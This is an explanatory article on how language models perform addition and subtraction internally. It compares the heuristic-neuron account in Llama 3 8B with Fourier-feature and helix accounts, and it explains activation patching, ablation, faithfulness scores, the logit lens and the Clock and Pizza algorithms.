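# Heuristic neurons and the Fourier and helix accounts of arithmetic in language models

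## How a language model answers a sum, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given "226-68=", a good model continues with "158", although no programmer gave it a rule for subtraction. The model learned whatever procedure it uses during training, which set its billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures from the weights and from the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Researchers often use arithmetic as a test case because the right answer is known and they can compare what they find with several known methods of calculating it.

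Researchers have proposed two competing accounts of how language models add and subtract. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large unordered set of narrow rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining angles. Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models of similar size, so the choice of model alone cannot explain their disagreement.

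### From prompt to answer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, first splits its input into tokens. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so the prompt "226-68=" becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, while Gemma 2 9B splits every number into digits. Most of the experiments use numbers that fit into one token, so the model has to produce the whole answer, here 158, in one step, without first writing down a units digit and carrying. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which work digit by digit might behave differently.

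Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in GPT-J. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds two contributions to it, one from attention and one from a feed-forward block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position, $l$ the layer, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output.

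Only attention moves information from one position to another. The model's prediction comes from the last position, the equals sign, so attention has to carry information about 226 and 68 there. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found one attention head in layer 16 that copies from the first number, one in layer 15 that copies from the second and one in layer 2 that copies from the operator. They then blocked any information that earlier heads might have carried into the positions these heads copy from, and performance did not change. The equals sign therefore receives information about 226 and 68 separately. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication takes twenty.

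The model has to combine the inputs after this delivery, in the MLP layers at the last position. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the vectors at each layer and position, and they succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) locates the step more precisely in a 32-layer Llama model, for both plain addition and questions such as which month comes three months after January. Just before the MLP of layer 18, the two inputs lie in separate small subspaces, and an experimenter can swap either one without changing the other. The answer can be swapped just after that MLP.

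At the end, the model multiplies the last vector by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Another function turns the logits into probabilities. The model answers correctly if "158" has the highest logit.

### A neuron as a key and a value

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the description of them on which the work on arithmetic neurons depends. Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is

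$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's input. Each neuron $i$ has a key $\mathbf{k}_i$, and the dot product of input and key is the neuron's preactivation, which measures how well the input fits the key. The function $f$ converts the preactivation into an activation. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The activation then scales the neuron's value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, which stays fixed after training. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ on its own would directly raise the logit of "158" by 0.2, then with ReLU a preactivation of 3 directly raises it by 0.6, and a preactivation of −2 has no direct effect.

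Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model of English text. For each of 160 sampled keys, annotators found at least one recognisable pattern in the 25 text fragments that activated it most. One neuron, for example, was active on fragments that end in a range of times. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token ranked highest by the sum of the layer's value vectors was not the top token for any single neuron.

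Nikankin and colleagues applied this idea to arithmetic, with numerical patterns as keys and number tokens as values. For instance, one neuron they describe is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.

Llama models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors. One reading of the input passes through the nonlinear function and then multiplies the other:

$$\text{activation}_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i)\,(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$$

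The layer's output is still a sum of activations times fixed value vectors, so the key-value view still applies. But the activation can now be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value vector. The pattern a neuron responds to also depends on two readings at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied neurons in detail in GPT-J because its simpler neurons are easier to interpret, even though Llama 3.1 8B adds far more accurately.

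### Patching, ablation, faithfulness and the logit lens

Activation patching measures whether a component matters to an answer. Nikankin and colleagues run the model on "21+17=" and store the output of, say, one MLP layer. They then run "226-68=" and put the stored output in place of the one that the layer would have produced. If the layer matters, "158" becomes less probable and "38" more so. Their score averages the two relative changes:

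$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158)-P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

where $P^*$ is the probability after the patch. To take invented figures, if "38" rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and "158" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the two terms are 2 and 1 and the score is 1.5. Kantamneni and Tegmark patch in the opposite direction. They start from a prompt with the wrong first number, insert a vector from the right prompt, and record how far the logit of the right answer recovers. A high score in either version shows that the component carries something the answer depends on. It does not show what, and a head that merely copies 68 to the last position will score well.

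Ablation removes a component's contribution. If a neuron's activation averages 1.2 over all arithmetic prompts, zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which also removes the constant part of the neuron's contribution. Mean ablation holds the activation at 1.2, so it removes only the part that varies with the prompt.

Faithfulness turns ablation round and asks how much of the model's performance a chosen set of components keeps when everything else is at its average. Nikankin and colleagues take the logit of the correct answer, divide it by the highest logit of any token, and call the result $NL$. For a set of components $c$, faithfulness is

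$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated. If $NL$ is 0.2 with everything ablated, 1 for the full model and 0.92 for the chosen set, faithfulness is 0.72 divided by 0.8, or 0.9. Their set of heads and MLP layers in Llama 3 8B reached 0.96 on average. This is a score of logits and only a proxy for accuracy. A set of components that puts "158" a close second to "157" gets the answer wrong and can still have an $NL$ near 1.

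The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats an internal vector as though it were the final one and multiplies it by the output matrix to show which tokens it would promote. Geva and colleagues made the same kind of projection for value vectors. For one value vector in layer 15 of their model, the top-ranked token was "part", which was the next word in 92 per cent of the fragments that most activated that neuron. But the match between keys and values was close to zero in the lower ten layers, possibly because those layers code information in a different form. Logit-lens readings are therefore more reliable late in a network than early.

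### The circuit of 2023

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to find where a model does arithmetic. They gave GPT-J pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers and patched every attention block and every MLP, one at a time, at every position. The strong effects came from the first MLP at the number tokens and, at the last token, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

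The researchers added a control to separate components that carry the operands from components that carry the result. They chose pairs of sums with different numbers and the same answer, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. A component that carries the operands should still have a large effect on such a pair, and one that carries only the result should have almost none. Attention behaved much as before. At the last token, the MLPs in the later half of the network had accounted for 40.2 per cent of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale), and their share fell to 4.4 per cent. The drops were similar in three other models. The same MLPs accounted for only 8.7 per cent when GPT-J had to look up a number already in the prompt, so they do more than produce number words.

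Later work has supported this outline, and Nikankin and colleagues found the same structure in Llama 3 8B. The outline shows where the model computes the sum but not how. Two numbers go into a block of MLP layers and information about their sum comes out, but the layers could be looking up stored answers, combining many rough rules or using trigonometry.

### Residues, periods and the Clock algorithm

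The trigonometric idea came from much smaller networks. The residue of a number is what remains after division, so 95 has residue 5 modulo 10. Modular addition keeps only the residue of the sum, so on a twelve-hour clock, 10 plus 3 is 1. Residues repeat with a fixed period, like waves. The cosine and sine of $2\pi n/10$ each have the same value when $n$ is 5, 15 or 95, so together they record only the last digit of $n$.

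A few residues can identify a number exactly. This follows from the Chinese remainder theorem, which McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recall in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with residue 3 modulo 7 and residue 10 modulo 13, although several numbers in that range meet each condition alone.

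Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network first memorised these. Only after some 10,000 passes through the data did it answer unseen pairs correctly, a delayed jump known as grokking. Inside the finished network the team found a procedure that later authors named the Clock algorithm. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles by means of two identities:

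$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$
$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a\cos b + \cos a\sin b$$

Take adding 3 to 10 on a clock face. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The angle with cosine 0.866 and sine 0.5 is 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. Wrapping past twelve needs no separate step, because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same direction.

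The network still has to turn an angle into a choice among 113 answers. For each candidate $c$ it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. This value is 1 when $c$ is correct. If the network used a single circle and the 113 numbers went round it once, the value for the correct answer's neighbour would be 0.998, which is almost as high. The network therefore uses several circles at once. The main model of Nanda and colleagues used five, on which the numbers go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If the five circles are weighted equally, their cosines add up to 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for its neighbour.

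Several checks support this reading. A sum of the five predicted waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the error sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 fit a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that formula left accuracy unchanged. Researchers have examined few circuits in any network this thoroughly. But this network only added modulo 113, which wraps round, unlike ordinary addition. A model doing ordinary addition can get the last digit of 158 from a circle of period 10, but it needs another source for the 15.

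### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the network could lead it to a different solution. This solution, the Pizza algorithm, starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network has to find the right line, or slice. This requires an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock algorithm requires multiplication. The Pizza method has trouble when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A Pizza network with one circle left intact got 32.8 per cent of problems right, and one with three got 91.4 per cent.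 If even a task this small has more than one solution, evidence that a language model stores numbers on circles does not establish how it adds them.

Researchers dispute how different the two solutions are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all neurons that share a frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both models the inputs formed the same flat disc, which was thought to mark a Pizza. They conclude that both designs run one algorithm and that the pure Clock does not arise naturally. McCracken and colleagues had already argued that the known solutions are all versions of one scheme, in which each neuron picks out a loose set of candidate answers and the correct answer is where the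 sets overlap.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such neurons work together. In their networks for addition modulo 23, each of 512 neurons follows a single wave and gives a noisy, biased signal. The waves within each frequency group start at evenly spread points, so the errors cancel in the total, much as in a majority vote. These neurons would look like crude detectors to someone who inspected them one at a time, but analysing them as a group would reveal trigonometry.

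### Memorisation, heuristics and algorithms

Part of the disagreement over language models is about definitions. Nikankin and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean storing problems together with their answers. Their prompts use operands from 0 to 300, which makes 90,601 pairs for each operator before they discard those with unusable results, and a model that only memorised would need an entry for each. By an algorithm they mean a robust general procedure that works on any numbers, like the column addition that children learn. A heuristic is a rule that responds to one pattern in the input and promotes answers that fit it, but isn't enough to determine the answer alone. They place language models between memorisation and algorithm, describing them as combining many memorised rules, and they contrast Llama 3 8B's errors with what a genuine algorithm would do.

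Kantamneni and Tegmark use a looser definition of "algorithm". A model runs one if it represents the inputs in a definite form and transforms them, through identifiable stages, into a representation of the answer. They count GPT-J as running an algorithm although it solves only 80.5 per cent of their addition problems, because a sound procedure can still produce errors when its parts are noisy. They could not isolate the central step, a cosine identity, inside GPT-J, so they infer it from the inputs and outputs.

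If one side uses the stricter meaning and the other uses the looser one, "heuristics" and "algorithm" could both be true of the same model. There is also a substantive disagreement about what the MLP layers do at the equals sign. They might hold many narrow rules with no common plan, or they might carry out one procedure on angles. Or the rules might be what that procedure looks like when researchers examine one neuron at a time, as in the networks studied by He and colleagues.

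## Fourier features in a fine-tuned GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that a language model doing ordinary addition has periodic structure like that of the modular-addition networks. They describe this structure using Fourier features, which are fixed-period sines and cosines of a number that the model stores as directions in its activations.

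Their main model was GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a narrow set of examples, with 50 passes through 27,400 additions. The operands ran from 0 to 260, because GPT-2 has a single token for every number up to 520. Each pair of numbers came in one of five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." The model reached 99.74 per cent accuracy on 3,420 sums held back from training, which is about nine mistakes.

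Zhou and colleagues first applied the logit lens after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was seldom right but often within 10 of the right answer, and later layers corrected the error. They concluded that the model approximates the sum and then refines it. This pattern may partly be an artifact of the logit lens. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built classifiers from sine waves and used them on newer models without fine-tuning. They read the sum from early layers more accurately than previous work had, and they regard this as evidence against gradual refinement.

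### From a layer's output to a spectrum

The central analysis applies the logit lens to the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time, at the last position of the prompt. This gives a logit for each number from 0 to 520. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", whose answer is 108, the logits from the layer 33 MLP form a zigzag curve when plotted along the number line, high on even numbers and low on odd ones.

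A discrete Fourier transform rewrites any such curve as a sum of waves:

$$L(n) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{260}\left[a_k\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{520} + b_k\sin\frac{2\pi k n}{520}\right]$$

Component $k$ goes through $k$ cycles between 0 and 520, so its period is $520/k$. Its size is $\sqrt{a_k^2+b_k^2}$, and the relative values of $a_k$ and $b_k$ determine where its peaks lie. The constant $c_0$ raises every number equally, so it doesn't affect the answer. The spectrum is the list of sizes for all 260 components.

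Only a few of the short-period components were large. In the MLP of layer 33 the largest had period 2, which fits the zigzag, and in the attention output of layer 40 the largest had periods 5 and 10. Averaged over the test sums and the last 15 layers, both MLPs and attention had spikes near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLPs also had strong long-period components, which the attention layers lacked. Zhou and colleagues put the boundary between long and short periods at component 50, which has a period of 10.4, so the period-10 component only just counts as short.

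A wave with period 2.5 completes two full cycles every five numbers, so its value at a whole number depends only on that number's residue modulo 5, as with a wave of period 5.

### Rough size and residue

Zhou and colleagues propose that the long periods give the rough size of the answer and the short periods give its residues. A model would need both because the short periods can separate the answer from its neighbors but not from numbers 10 away. Suppose that waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 have equal weight and all peak at 108. Their sum is 4 at 108 and −0.69 at 107 and 109, but it is also 4 at 98, 118 and every other number that ends in 8.

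A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 has the opposite weakness. It is 1 at 108 and 0.99993 at 107, so it hardly separates neighbours. At 118 it is 0.993, a small difference that can still affect the answer if the wave has a large enough weight or other long waves add to it. The long wave doesn't have to peak exactly at 108. If it peaked at 111, it would still be higher at 108 than at 98 or 118, and the short waves would pick out 108 from the numbers near it. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is why training leaves the long waves imprecise. Placing the peak of a period-520 wave exactly is like choosing among 520 classes, whereas a period-2 wave has only two possible positions.

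They checked this by keeping a single wave in the output of every layer and removing the others. With only period 2, the model's answer had the correct parity 99.59 per cent of the time. With only period 520, it was exactly right about 3.5 per cent of the time, and the errors formed a bell curve around the correct answer. For the sum of 15 and 93, the five largest waves in the final logits were enough to single out 108.

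### The filtering experiments

A spectrum shows which waves are in a layer's output, but not whether the model depends on them. To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered the layers by replacing each output with the nearest vector whose number logits contain none of the unwanted waves, then measured accuracy on the test sums. Without filtering, accuracy was 99.74 per cent.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long periods (%) | Accuracy without short periods (%) |
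|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12 | 78.36 |
| MLP | 35.89 | 98.10 |
| Both | 5.94 | 27.08 |

The errors fit the proposal well. Removing the long-period Fourier features from the MLPs produced wrong answers that were off by multiples of 10, including 50 and 100, so the last digit was still correct. Removing the short-period features from the attention layers produced wrong answers that were off by less than 6.

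From this, Zhou and colleagues assign rough size mainly to the MLPs and residues mainly to attention. The bottom row of the table shows a less clean division. Removing short periods from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by less than two points, but removing them after the attention layers have lost theirs lowers it by another 51. The MLPs evidently carry residue information too, which matters when attention no longer supplies it. Attention also contributes something to rough size, as the conference version of the paper notes and the first version did not. The two columns are hard to compare because the short-period filter deletes several times as many directions as the long-period one. It is safer to compare attention and MLPs under the same filter.

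### Where the waves come from

The waves are present before fine-tuning. In pretrained GPT-2-XL, the embeddings of number tokens (the vectors with which they enter the network) have spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns in two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and Phi-2.

To see what pretraining contributes, they trained a GPT-2-XL with random initial weights on the same additions, for 500 passes instead of 50, and it reached 94.44 per cent accuracy. Neither its embeddings nor its layers had the short-period spikes, and its wrong answers were off by only 1 or 2, as expected of a model that estimates the size of the answer without determining its residue. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95 per cent from random initial weights. With pretrained embeddings held fixed and all other weights initialized randomly, it reached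 100 per cent in each of five runs, and the spikes appeared in most of its layers.

The pretrained embeddings clearly help, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of their periodic part. They also group numbers by size, and the small model received that information too. The 94.44 per cent result shows that a transformer can get most of these sums right with no visible short-period waves.

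*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger exception. Its wave-based classifier recovered the value of a number from its embedding almost perfectly in most of the models tested, but did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the wave pattern. That model still got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. Accurate addition evidently does not require sinusoidal embeddings, though the model's later layers may still build waves.

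### Models without arithmetic fine-tuning

Nikankin and colleagues object that the main evidence for Fourier features comes from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, and they consider these features only part of a more complex mechanism. Fine-tuning could strengthen a method that was weak after pretraining, or create a new one.

Zhou and colleagues also examined models they had not fine-tuned. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2 four worked examples in the prompt, and the last 15 layers of both had spikes near the same four periods. Multiples of 10 made up 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors and 73 per cent of Phi-2's. They could examine only the answers of three closed models. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87 per cent of PaLM-2's.

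This evidence is much weaker than the filtering results because Zhou and colleagues report no filtering for any of these models. An error of exactly 10 means the model got the last digit right and the size wrong, but it could get the last digit without using waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the evidence on larger models preliminary. They did find periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's number representations and base their helix on them, but they are more cautious about long periods. They include a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

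The claim that attention computes the residues transfers least well, since in the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, attention delivers the operands and the MLPs combine them. Fine-tuning or the prompts may explain the difference. In "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" several tokens follow the second number. MLPs at those positions could compute a residue that attention then carries to the end, and an analysis of only the last position would attribute the residue to attention.

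### Spikes without separable residues

Fu, Zhou and their two colleagues from the 2024 study later worked with Mikhail Belkin on *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which questioned how much can be inferred from a Fourier spectrum. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained system they examined, from large transformers to older word vectors. The spikes also appeared when they used no model and simply counted how often each number occurs in a body of text.

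They therefore distinguish between a spike at period $T$ and a linear probe's ability to read a number's residue modulo $T$ from its embedding. A linear probe is a simple classifier that draws flat boundaries between groups. They score probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect accuracy. Guessing a last digit succeeds one time in ten, so 55 per cent accuracy gives a kappa of 50 per cent.

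The difference follows from what a spike measures. Sort $N$ numbers into $T$ groups by residue, let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$, and let $\mu$ be the overall average. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics (the periods $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on), then

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

So the power at period $T$ depends only on how far apart the group averages are, while a linear probe also needs the members of each group to stay close to their average. Without that power, the probe can do no better than chance, but Fu and colleagues prove that it may barely beat chance however large the power is.

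Their proof embeds each number $n$ as a single value, 5 times its last digit plus $B$ times the number of complete tens. With $B$ at 0.03, 15 becomes 25.03 and 95 becomes 25.27. All numbers up to 999 that end in 5 fall between 25 and 28, and those that end in 6 fall between 30 and 33, so a probe can separate them easily. With $B$ at 50, 15 becomes 75, 16 becomes 80 and 95 becomes 475. The numbers are now in their ordinary order with the last digits interleaved, and no linear probe can get more than 10.9 per cent right. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases.

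Real networks can fail in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The probe for last digits reached a kappa of 85 per cent in a transformer but stayed at chance in an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Yet the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

They then varied the training conditions one at a time:

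- **Data.** Replacing every number in the text with a random one, drawn at the original frequencies, left the spikes in place but reduced the probe to chance. Moving real sequences of numbers into unrelated texts lowered kappa for last digits from 85.4 to 28.8 per cent.
- **Architecture.** Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM from chance to 39 per cent for last digits.
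- **Optimizer.** The transformer reached 85.4 per cent with one rule for updating weights, Muon, and 72.1 with another, AdamW. For a different architecture, Mamba-2, AdamW did slightly better.
- **Tokenizer.** In models trained only on addition, residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 became separable when the tokenizer split long numbers into three-digit pieces. They did not when every number was a single token.

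Modular addition can explain the tokenizer result. When a sum spans several tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task contains modular addition. Single-token sums don't involve modular addition, and consistent with this explanation, the GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch on such sums developed no short-period spikes.

A model can also learn separable residues from the contexts in which numbers appear in ordinary text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation for the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, and the paper proves that this kind of symmetry can produce a circle in word embeddings.

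Fu and colleagues name the 2024 study among those that inferred modular structure from spectra, an inference they call unreliable. The conclusion still holds for GPT-2-XL, because their probes on its pretrained embeddings reached 99.8 per cent for residues modulo 2, 98.4 per cent modulo 5 and 99.4 per cent modulo 10. Probes on Llama 3 8B reached 100 per cent on all three.

### Why a spectrum does not identify a method

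We can't tell how a layer produced its output from the spikes in that output's spectrum, just as we can't tell how a model adds its inputs from the way it stores them. For example, if a neuron responds to sums ending in 8 and its value vector promotes 8, 18, 28 and so on, the spectrum of that pattern has spikes at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. A neuron that promotes every number from 150 to 180 adds mostly long periods. Many such neurons together could give the MLP layers a spectrum much like the one Zhou and colleagues found, without any step that adds angles. Filtering wouldn't distinguish the two mechanisms, because removing the short periods would damage the last digit in either case.

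Intervening on the waves directly gives stronger evidence that a model uses them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* trained probes on addition problems to find Fourier features in Llama, then changed the angle of each wave at layer 18 to that of a different number. This steered the model's answers towards that number on other tasks, such as questions about months. Later layers therefore use these waves to get the answer, whether earlier MLPs produced them by adding angles or by applying many separate rules.

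## Heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B

While Zhou and colleagues measured the output of whole layers, Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons within them. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, with no extra training on arithmetic, and repeated their main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The researchers' prompts combine two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four basic operators and include no worked examples. Division ignores the remainder, so the right answer to "45÷4=" is 11. They left out prompts whose answer is negative or too large for a single token. On the rest, Llama 3 8B gets 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 84 per cent of multiplications and 92 per cent of divisions.

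The circuit they found by patching has a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition and 0.98 for subtraction, but only 0.90 for multiplication. Their probes could read the answer only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards, so they searched for neurons in the last 16 layers at that position. The answer becomes readable gradually. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), probes trained on the same model passed 50 per cent accuracy only at layer 19.

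### From layers to neurons

Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons by patching them one at a time. In layer 17, for example, a few neurons have a large effect and the great majority have almost none. The team then kept only the highest-ranked neurons in each of the 16 layers and held the others at their average activation. Faithfulness stayed high for all four operators with 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5 per cent of the total), or 3,200 neurons for each operator.

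This is good evidence that the calculation depends on a small part of each layer, although mean ablation leaves the other neurons' average contributions in place.

The four operators depend on partly different neurons. The team measured the overlap between two operators as intersection over union, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average is 54 per cent, which the team considers low enough to treat the operators as four separate circuits. But the share of each set that is common to both is higher. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with an overlap of 54 per cent have about 2,240 neurons in common, or 70 per cent of each set. Most of the neurons that matter for addition therefore matter for subtraction too, although they may follow different rules in the two tasks.

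### Five types of rule

The researchers next plotted each neuron's activation as a heat map, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the maps have simple shapes. If a neuron responds to the size of the first number, its map shows a band parallel to one axis. If it responds to the size of the sum, the band is diagonal, because all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal line. Regular stripes indicate a residue. From these shapes the team drew up five types of rule by eye:

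| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in a given interval | Sums from 240 to 270 (layer 31, neuron 9208) |
| Modulo | A number has a given residue | Subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8 (layer 29, neuron 1647) |
| Digit pattern | A number has given digits in given places | Sums with 6 as the tens digit (layer 31, neuron 2919) |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtractions of a number from itself (layer 30, neuron 8806) |
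| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 (layer 24, neuron 9306) |

A heuristic neuron is an MLP neuron whose activity matches a range, modulo or digit-pattern rule. The rule can apply to either operand or to the result.

Nikankin and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect heuristics. A direct heuristic neuron depends on both operands, and its value vector promotes the results that fit its rule. For example, the neuron for identical operands raises the logit of "0" when both operands of a subtraction are the same.

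An indirect heuristic neuron depends on a single operand, and its value vector often carries information for later layers instead of promoting possible answers. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 has two indirect heuristic labels for addition, one for the first operand having residue 2 modulo 5 and one for the second. Of the ten number tokens that its value vector promotes most strongly, nine end in 2. But when both operands have residue 2, the sum has residue 4, so it ends in 4 or 9. Any contribution this neuron makes to the answer must therefore go through later layers.

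### From 226 and 68 to 158

Llama 3 8B starts computing "226-68=" in the first MLP, at the number tokens. As in the later layers, about 1 per cent of this MLP's neurons are enough for high faithfulness, and several of them respond to simple properties of a single number. For example, neuron 7101 is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and neuron 8969 is active for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Attention then carries information about both numbers to the equals sign.

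One neuron at the equals sign is active when the second number lies between 5 and 25 modulo 50, that is, from 5 to 25, 55 to 75 (which includes 68), 105 to 125 and so on. This is an indirect heuristic, since knowing only the second number does little to narrow down the answer. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the tokens in that interval. Another direct heuristic neuron is active when the result ends in 8, and it promotes numbers ending in 8.

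Together, the two direct rules leave 158, 168 and 178. Suppose, for illustration, that each rule adds 0.3 to the logits of the numbers it promotes, and that a hypothetical third rule adds 0.3 to the logit of every number with residue 2 modulo 3. Only 158 fits all three rules, so its logit rises by 0.9, while no other number's rises by more than 0.6. No rule determines the answer alone, and none has to be exact if enough others promote 158. McCracken and colleagues described the networks for modular addition in similar terms.

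Most heuristic neurons have rules that 158 does not fit. One is the subtraction neuron for multiples of 8, because 158 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. Its rule would apply to "226-66=", whose answer is 160. The ten number tokens that its value vector promotes most are 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768. All ten are multiples of 8, but they are also all multiples of 16, and nine are multiples of 32, so the label is correct but does not fully describe what the neuron does.

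Other labels are less accurate. The addition neuron for sums with 6 as the tens digit has a second label, for sums that end in 64, but seven of its ten top tokens end in 63. The neuron that responds when the second number is between 5 and 25 modulo 50 matches none of the five types exactly, because its rule combines an interval with a residue. Its activity repeats every 50 numbers, so a researcher looking for Fourier features could equally describe it as a wave with period 50.

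### Matching neurons to rules

Hand-picked examples can't show how common heuristic neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that compares each important neuron with each rule. One of their examples is neuron 2850 in layer 29, which they test on addition against the rule that the sum lies between 150 and 180. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of operands, which gives a grid of 301 by 301 values.
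2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's value vector, which gives a logit for every number token.
3. Multiply each activation by the logit of that prompt's correct answer. If the activation on "145+14=" were 2 and the logit of "159" were 0.3, the neuron would contribute 0.6 to the right answer.
4. List the prompts that fit the rule. There are 5,146 pairs with a sum from 150 to 180.
5. List the same number of prompts from the other side, taking those on which the neuron contributes most to the right answer.
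6. Count the prompts on both lists and divide by the length of one list. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For rules about operands, the algorithm skips steps 2 and 3 and ranks the prompts by activation alone. If $P_H$ is the set of $k$ prompts that fit rule $H$, and $T_k(n)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked prompts for neuron $n$, the score is

$$s(n,H) = \frac{|T_k(n)\cap P_H|}{k}$$

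In the example, a neuron with a score of 0.6 would have about 3,090 of its top 5,146 prompts inside the interval. The team had no independent record of which neurons follow which rules, so they chose the threshold by manually estimating how many false matches and misses each value produced.

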